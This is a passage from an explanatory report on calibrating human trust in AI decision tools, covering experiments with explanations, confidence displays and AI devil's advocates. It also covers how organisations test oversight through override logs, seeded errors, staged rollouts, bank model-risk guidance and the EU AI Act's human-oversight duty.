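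Calibration reduced the average gap between the model's probabilities and actual results from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But it did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its predictions.

Calibration could still be useful despite this result. People answered on a five-point scale, which could easily be too coarse to show their response to a correction of 6 to 9 points. Each version of the model also had only 30 to 35 users per experiment. Even if calibration doesn't change how individuals respond, a lender still needs accurate probabilities to decide how much to set aside for defaults.

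Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated probabilities for the way people tend to perceive them. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, the tool can display 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%. With this adjustment, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely.

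Following a prediction more closely doesn't necessarily mean making a better decision. The adjustment also made the displayed figures misleading, so someone who copied the 90% into a report would overstate the evidence. This was the opposite of the cautious display that improved calibration among novices in the blood-cell study.

Other evidence on showing people the AI's confidence is more positive. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that when people could see how confident the AI was, they relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

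Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can mislead someone who has information of her own, as Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, explain. Suppose a tool gives some patients a 60% chance of being ill and others 80%, and both figures are right on average:

| | Tool says 60% | Tool says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctor thinks are probably ill | 90% are ill | 70% are ill |
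| An equal number of other patients | 30% are ill | 90% are ill |

Among patients the doctor already thinks are ill, a higher figure from the tool indicates a lower risk of illness. A sensible doctor would not expect this, so she will make mistakes if she treats the higher figure as stronger evidence of illness. The researchers call the tool and the doctor "aligned" if the chance of illness never falls as the confidence of either one rises.

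Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that alignment makes it easier to learn from experience. If a doctor has five levels of confidence and the tool has 100, she may have to learn the best decision for 500 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only five cut-offs, one for each of her confidence levels. Their proofs concern an ideal learner who always finds out the right answer, so they don't show that real doctors would learn this quickly.

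### Explaining the advice

An explanation should help people check advice by showing how the tool reached it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's advice with 101 US radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years' experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. Some had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

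Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right on 12.2 percentage points more cases than those without AI, and 7.2 points more than those who saw only a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but the rates at which they followed its advice only partly support this:

| What radiologists saw | Right diagnosis, sound explanation: followed | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation: followed |
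|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only, with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice equally often whether GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning or little or no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning probably owed part of its advantage to GPT-4 being right more often in that format, on 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

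The experiment provides better evidence that some explanations do harm. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses usually followed GPT-4's first choice even when it was wrong. They may have felt that such a long list covered every possibility. The figures for wrong advice come from only a few cases, though, and GPT-4 is an old model. The study measured accuracy and reliance, not confidence.

Step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At 240 words a minute, the extra words take about half a minute to read. Checking whether the reasoning is correct could take much longer.

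Explanations are most useful when they make advice quicker to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, an auditor can quickly check a claim that a contract allows refunds if the tool points to the clause, but a paragraph about why the contract "seems risky" gives her little to check.

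*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes research in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible contradictions were associated with less over-reliance. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a field experiment at an Asian microloan company. Human reviewers reduced defaults compared with the machine alone when they had both explanations and extensive information about borrowers.

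Results from online volunteers may not apply to professionals. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and volunteers 75.5% of the time. When the AI added written reasoning, the groups' error rates no longer differed significantly. Expertise may protect people less when a wrong answer comes with a plausible argument.

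### Assigning someone to disagree

A devil's advocate has the job of arguing against the group's preferred choice. This should make it easier to raise doubts, because disagreeing with the boss is part of the role. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes an early version, developed by Chiang and colleagues, in which a language model argued against either an AI's recommendation or the majority of a group.

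Later work provides more evidence about how people feel when an AI raises objections than about whether the objections help groups catch errors. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the AI's objections had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought the discussion wasn't worth the energy if the outcome would be the same. The researchers suggest that too many objections could overload a group and lead to worse decisions.

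*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes one such opponent. The researchers told a model to identify the job applicant a group preferred, choose a rival and give strong reasons for considering that rival. The model had to use no more than 75 words, stick to facts about the applicants and avoid saying which qualities mattered most.

A model with these instructions will object whether the group is right or wrong. Suppose a committee's first choice is right 80% of the time, and objections lead it to abandon 30% of its wrong choices and 5% of its right ones. In 100 decisions, it corrects six mistakes and makes four new ones. If it abandons 10% of its right choices instead, it makes eight new mistakes and does worse than it would without the objections. The objections also take more staff time than you might expect from a short message, because ten extra minutes of discussion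 among five people uses 50 minutes.

Because the model always objects, an objection is not evidence that the first choice was wrong. Committee members should become less confident only if the objection includes a fact they had overlooked or an argument they can't answer. A model given only the files the members have can do little more than draw attention to what those files already contain.

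## How can an institution keep testing its own confidence?

A traffic-light rating or a written explanation may help people catch errors during a trial but stop helping a year later, when staff have got used to it or the supplier has changed the tool. To notice this, an organisation has to keep measuring how many mistakes it makes and how many its managers expect. It has to take some of these measurements early, because it can't once everyone is using the tool.

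### Before the tool arrives

For several months before adoption, staff can record how likely each of their decisions is to be right. Managers can forecast totals, such as how many of the next 1,000 decisions will be wrong, with an 80% range. The managers' forecasts matter as much as the staff's because managers decide how much money to set aside for mistakes and how many reviewers to employ.

These records show whether the organisation was already overconfident, but only if there are enough of them. If perfectly calibrated managers made 50 forecasts, about 40 outcomes would fall inside their 80% ranges, though anything from 35 to 45 could easily happen by chance. With ten forecasts, even six outcomes inside the ranges wouldn't be surprising. Managers who know that someone will check their ranges may also make them very wide to be safe, so the organisation should track how wide the ranges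 are as well as how often they contain the outcome.

### Introducing the tool in stages

A company with 12 branches could introduce the tool at three of them each quarter, in random order. The branches still waiting would show how confidence and accuracy were changing without the tool.

The company could instead randomise individual cases, as the American car-loan company did. This produces far more data and works well for measuring profit or accuracy, but less well for measuring confidence, because people who use a tool on some cases can carry its level of confidence over to the rest. Participants in the income-guessing experiment did this even after they lost access to the AI. Comparing whole branches avoids most of this problem, but with only 12 branches, one unusual manager could distort the result.

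Slow effects, such as a loss of skill, may not show up, because the comparison ends when the last branch gets the tool. Making people wait can also be unsafe. If a good trial has already shown that a tool prevents serious harm, a hospital shouldn't withhold it to get a cleaner comparison. It could instead give the tool to every ward and vary how doctors use it, for example whether they see its answer immediately or after recording their own.

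### Testing on local cases

In branches still waiting for the tool, the organisation can run it and record its answers without showing them to staff. If the tool gave 200 borrowers a 5% risk of default, for example, a lender could later check whether about 10 of them defaulted. Because staff and the tool judge each case separately, the organisation can also see how often they make the same mistakes.

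A background test doesn't show how well people will use the tool. In one trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored much lower than GPT-4 did alone. The test's results also go out of date when the supplier changes the model or the organisation takes on different customers.

This kind of test is usually safe because nobody acts on the tool's answers. But if the hidden tool detects a brain bleed that the doctor has missed, someone outside the test has to see the alert and pass it on.

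### Logging overrides and their outcomes

An override log should cover every case, including those where staff followed the tool, and record the tool's recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any difference and the eventual outcome. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. Staff override it 100 times and are right in 60 of them. Human review has then reduced the number of errors only from 100 to 80, because staff accepted 40 wrong recommendations and overturned 40 correct ones. If the log covered only overrides, managers would see that staff were usually right when they disagreed with the tool, but would not see the 40 wrong recommendations staff accepted. They might then think that human review was catching nearly all the tool's errors.

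*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a fuller record for companies that use AI in their own AI research. For a random sample of outputs, a company would record whether a person reviewed each one, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, and when someone found them. The timing matters because a defect found after the review is one the reviewer missed.

Logs can still mislead if some outcomes are easier to discover than others. *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, points out that a checker who rejects a genuine ID may soon learn of the mistake, because the customer can produce another document, but if she accepts a fake, she may never find out. A log based on this feedback would make her look too suspicious and encourage her to accept more IDs. A lender's log has the opposite gap, because it shows the bad loans that the lender approved but not the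 good ones it refused.

### Deciding some cases without AI

A clinic could have its doctors handle a random 1 in 50 cases without the tool. This would show how well they would perform during an outage, and whether they still had the skill to recognise the tool's mistakes. A clinic with 10,000 cases a year would get 200 for the test. If the doctors were right on 80% of them, the margin of error would be 5 to 6 percentage points either way, so the clinic could detect a large loss of skill but not a small one. The doctors may also concentrate harder when they know they are working without the tool, in which case the result would overstate their usual performance.

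Withholding the tool is unsafe if it reliably catches dangerous conditions that doctors miss. In that case, doctors could record their own answer and then see the tool's before anyone acts on either. They could also judge old cases whose outcomes the clinic already knows.

### Planting known errors

Many airports already routinely test security screeners with planted threats. They use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. Guns and bombs are so rare in luggage that screeners would otherwise hardly ever learn whether they would spot one. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method measures how well screeners detect threats and gives them feedback.

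Planted targets may also improve people's performance. People tend to miss things that seldom appear, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which adding targets helped them find rare ones. A short test can therefore overstate how well reviewers normally do. If 10,000 cases contain 100 real errors, planting 100 more doubles the number that reviewers encounter, and they may be more alert until the test ends. Planting errors all year round avoids this problem because reviewers then always work under test conditions.

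*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that seeded errors only show whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. An organisation can reduce this weakness by planting many kinds. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors in scientific papers, drawn from a list of 62 types. Some were omissions, such as deleting the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. An organisation could similarly plant an AI summary that leaves out a contract's refund clause. Reviewers who only check what the summary includes would probably miss the omission.

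That test also found that different language models caught surprisingly different errors. This suggests that several AI reviewers may catch more errors than one would, although Kelly and colleagues found evidence that models often fail on the same question. The test didn't measure false alarms, which an organisation should also record, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

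The organisation also has to test the whole process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of seeded flaws that get past both their AI monitors and human reviewers. Suppose a monitor flags 70 of 100 seeded flaws and passes them to reviewers, who catch 80% of what they see. The reviewers catch 56, and the other 44 get through. A company that tested only the reviewers would report a catch rate of 80%, and might think only 20 had got through.

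Planted errors are dangerous if anyone can act on them. An airport adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a bag rather than putting one in the bag. A false dose in a live medical record could reach a patient, so a hospital should plant errors in simulated cases or copies of old ones. An audit firm would need someone outside the team to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone signs the audit opinion. Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not where.

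### A worked example

Suppose an organisation's reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors before it adopts a tool, and 60 of 100 a year later. The catch rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but chance could have made the measured fall larger or smaller than the real one. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.063

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points either way. With fewer seeded errors, the margin is much wider:

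| Seeded errors in each period | Caught before | Caught a year later | Fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 points | 8 to 32 points |
| 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 points | −5 to 45 points |

With 25 errors in each period, the interval includes zero, so the organisation couldn't rule out that its reviewers were as good as before. It shouldn't conclude that nothing had changed either, because the interval also includes a fall of 45 points.

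The calculation assumes each seeded error is an independent test. If ten reviewers each see ten of them, a few careless reviewers could account for most of the misses. A modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer would widen the first interval to about 3 to 37 points. The errors also have to be equally hard to spot in both periods, so the organisation could prepare 200 in advance and randomly choose 100 for each test.

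Even a clear fall doesn't show that the tool caused it. Suppose similar branches without the tool went from 80 to 75 over the same year, also with 100 seeded errors in each test. The fall at the branches with the tool was 15 points larger, but the interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 32. Doubling the number of seeded errors in every test would narrow it to between 3 and 27. An organisation therefore needs many more seeded errors to find out whether the tool is responsible than to find out whether its reviewers have got worse.

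So far, the example measures only how well reviewers detect errors. To measure the organisation's calibration, managers also have to state the catch rate they expect before they see the result. Suppose the tool makes 500 errors a year and managers still believe that reviewers catch 80% of them. They will plan for 100 errors to get through, when the true number is about 200.

Managers can also use the seeded errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers find 30 real errors and catch 80% of the seeded ones, there were probably about 38 real errors, and they missed 8. If they catch only 60% of the seeded ones, there were probably about 50, and they missed 20. Without the seeded errors, managers could not tell these two cases apart from the records. These estimates are right only if real errors are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones.

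### Who should act on the results?

A manager who sees a disappointing result can easily find a reason to wait for another, so the organisation should decide in advance what result would lead to a change. For example, it might bring in a second reviewer whenever the team catches fewer than 70% of seeded errors. With 100 seeded errors, a team whose true catch rate was still 80% would trigger this rule by chance less than 1% of the time, and a team whose rate had fallen to 60% would fail to trigger it about 2.5% of the time. With only 25 seeded errors, those figures would rise to 11% and 15%.

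Airport screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain. Retraining makes sense if one person is doing badly. But if most of the staff get worse after the organisation adopts a tool, the cause is more likely to be the tool, the workload or the design of the job, and front-line staff usually can't change any of these.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects mistakes in individual scans, a system designer watches for patterns across many scans and retrains the model if necessary, and a compliance officer can insist on changes when the system doesn't comply with the rules. AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* recommends a similar division between the staff who use a tool, a risk team that monitors it, and internal auditors who verify the results. Both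 schemes let someone other than the tool's users discover that everyone is making the same mistake.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. A reviewer who must approve 300 cases a day and can't slow the work down is in this position. Her approval may reassure managers but catch few errors. Paying her for each error she finds might not solve the problem, since the Chinese lender's officers seem to have trusted good software less once their evaluation depended on defaults.

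Acting on the results doesn't have to mean keeping or dropping the tool. In Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, an organisation combines the tool's recommendation with one from a method it has already validated:

decision = α × tool's recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. If a tool suggests a credit limit of £200,000, the established method suggests £100,000 and α is 0.3, the limit will be £130,000. The organisation raises α as evidence for the tool accumulates and lowers it when the evidence gets worse. It does not raise α merely because the tool's confidence score rises.

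Dixon compared a version of this policy with five simpler ones in simulations, and also tested it on historical market data. The policy did best overall across tools of varying quality, although a simpler rule that pulled decisions towards the established method did better when the tool was always poor. The scores depended on how Dixon weighed the benefits of using AI against the risks, and the study didn't involve a working organisation. The study supports adjusting a tool's authority gradually, but doesn't show that managers would do so correctly.

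### "Effective challenge" in American banks

American bank supervisors called for "effective challenge" of models in their 2011 guidance, and they kept the idea when they replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts must understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

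Each of these conditions prevents a different failure. A junior analyst might understand a credit model but be unable to stop a director from using it. A senior executive could stop the director but might not notice that the model's predictions were too low. The model's builder might have the knowledge and the authority, but also a reason to defend it.

The supervisors also recommend "outcomes analysis", comparing a model's predictions with what happened. This can reveal poor calibration while there is still time to act. The subprime default model that Rajan and colleagues built underestimated two-year defaults even on loans made in 2001. A lender using such a model could have known this by the end of 2003, before making the 2004 to 2006 loans, for which the predictions were much worse. The supervisors expect banks to monitor models bought from suppliers too, even if the banks can't see the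 code or data behind them.

The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 text had no size threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). The new version also drops explicit expectations of boards, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. A bank can still give its board final responsibility.

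The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. It covers a neural network that predicts defaults, but not a language model that drafts the recommendation to approve a loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer systems. In the meantime, the agencies expect banks to rely on their own risk management for tools outside the guidance.

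### The duty of human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, medicine and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The requirement does not apply yet. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias".

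The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that the earlier date covers stand-alone tools that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

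Many existing tools may be exempt from the duty for longer, because it will apply to systems already in use on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. A private bank could keep using a credit-scoring tool it bought in 2026 without ever coming under Article 14, as long as the tool's design stayed much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but must take measures to support their learning.

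Awareness of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI answers critically. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether the law should regulate the risk of this bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

They also point out that the law makes the supplier responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while many causes of that bias arise in the organisation using the tool. A supplier can add a warning to the screen, but it can't give a hospital's doctors more time to read it. The law separately requires users to assign oversight to competent people, but this only partly addresses the causes within the organisation.

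Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a tool often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this may be impossible to establish. Seeded errors would help in some cases, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. They help less with questions on which experts may disagree, such as whether a hiring decision was fair.

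### Can human oversight make a flawed tool look safe?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the requirement gives a false sense of security and lets governments adopt tools they should have rejected. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green also says that overseers often have many cases and little time.

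A hypothetical benefits office will not accept an error rate above 5%, but its AI tool is wrong in 20% of cases. The office adds a human reviewer and approves the tool because it assumes she will catch 80% of the errors, which would leave an error rate of 4%. If she catches only 30%, the true error rate is 14%, and the office's overconfidence in her has led it to approve a tool it would otherwise have rejected.

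Green argues that even effective oversight could legitimise a tool that nobody should use. For example, an office might correct most of the mistakes of a tool that predicts benefit fraud but never ask whether to make such predictions about people at all. The office couldn't answer that question by testing its oversight with seeded errors.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give a partial answer by suggesting that organisations can test oversight instead of assuming it works. Overseers could monitor a system for a set period while researchers count the faulty outputs the overseers detect and measure how accurately they override them. Such a test would have exposed the benefits office's mistake before the office approved the tool.

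Completing a checklist is easier than testing whether human oversight works. One of the questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is whether more than one person oversees each case. A company could truthfully answer yes even if both people copied the tool's answer. Langer and colleagues say that checklists can suggest compliance without showing that oversight works. But they also warn that proper tests need time and expertise, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that an organisation may have to repeat the tests when the system or the staff change. Small firms could find such testing especially hard.

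One proposal is to combine checklists with tests, for example by running a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. This would save money, but it could miss the most worrying cases. A hospital that had trained all its doctors and given them a way to override the tool would get a very clear result on the checklist, yet its doctors might still follow most of the tool's errors. It would be safer to test a random selection of organisations, including some with perfect checklist results.

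Green also wants governments to run experiments before they adopt a tool and to track overrides afterwards, so he agrees with Langer and colleagues that oversight needs evidence. His criticism still applies if an organisation may use a tool until someone shows that its oversight fails, but is much weaker if the organisation must first show that its oversight works.

### Which of these measures have researchers tested?

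Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly for purposes other than improving an organisation's calibration:

| Measure | Kind of evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Planting rare targets | Laboratory experiments | Detection |
| Random comparison of AI with normal practice | Trials in car lending and breast screening | Profit and defaults; cancers found |
| Telling people the outcome after each decision | Online experiments | Individuals' confidence and calibration |
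| Adjusting a tool's authority to its record | Simulations and historical market data | A score for the policy |
| Local validation | Surveys of hospitals | How many hospitals did it |
| Override logs, effective challenge and awareness of automation bias | Recommendations, guidance and law | No measured effect |

The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on feedback, but their results were mixed, and they tested individuals who learned the answer within seconds. An organisation's override log provides similar information much more slowly, and managers have to read it and be willing to act on it.

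Some of the measures can be useful without improving calibration. A random comparison or a seeded-error test mainly shows whether confidence is justified, and its benefit depends on what managers do with the result.
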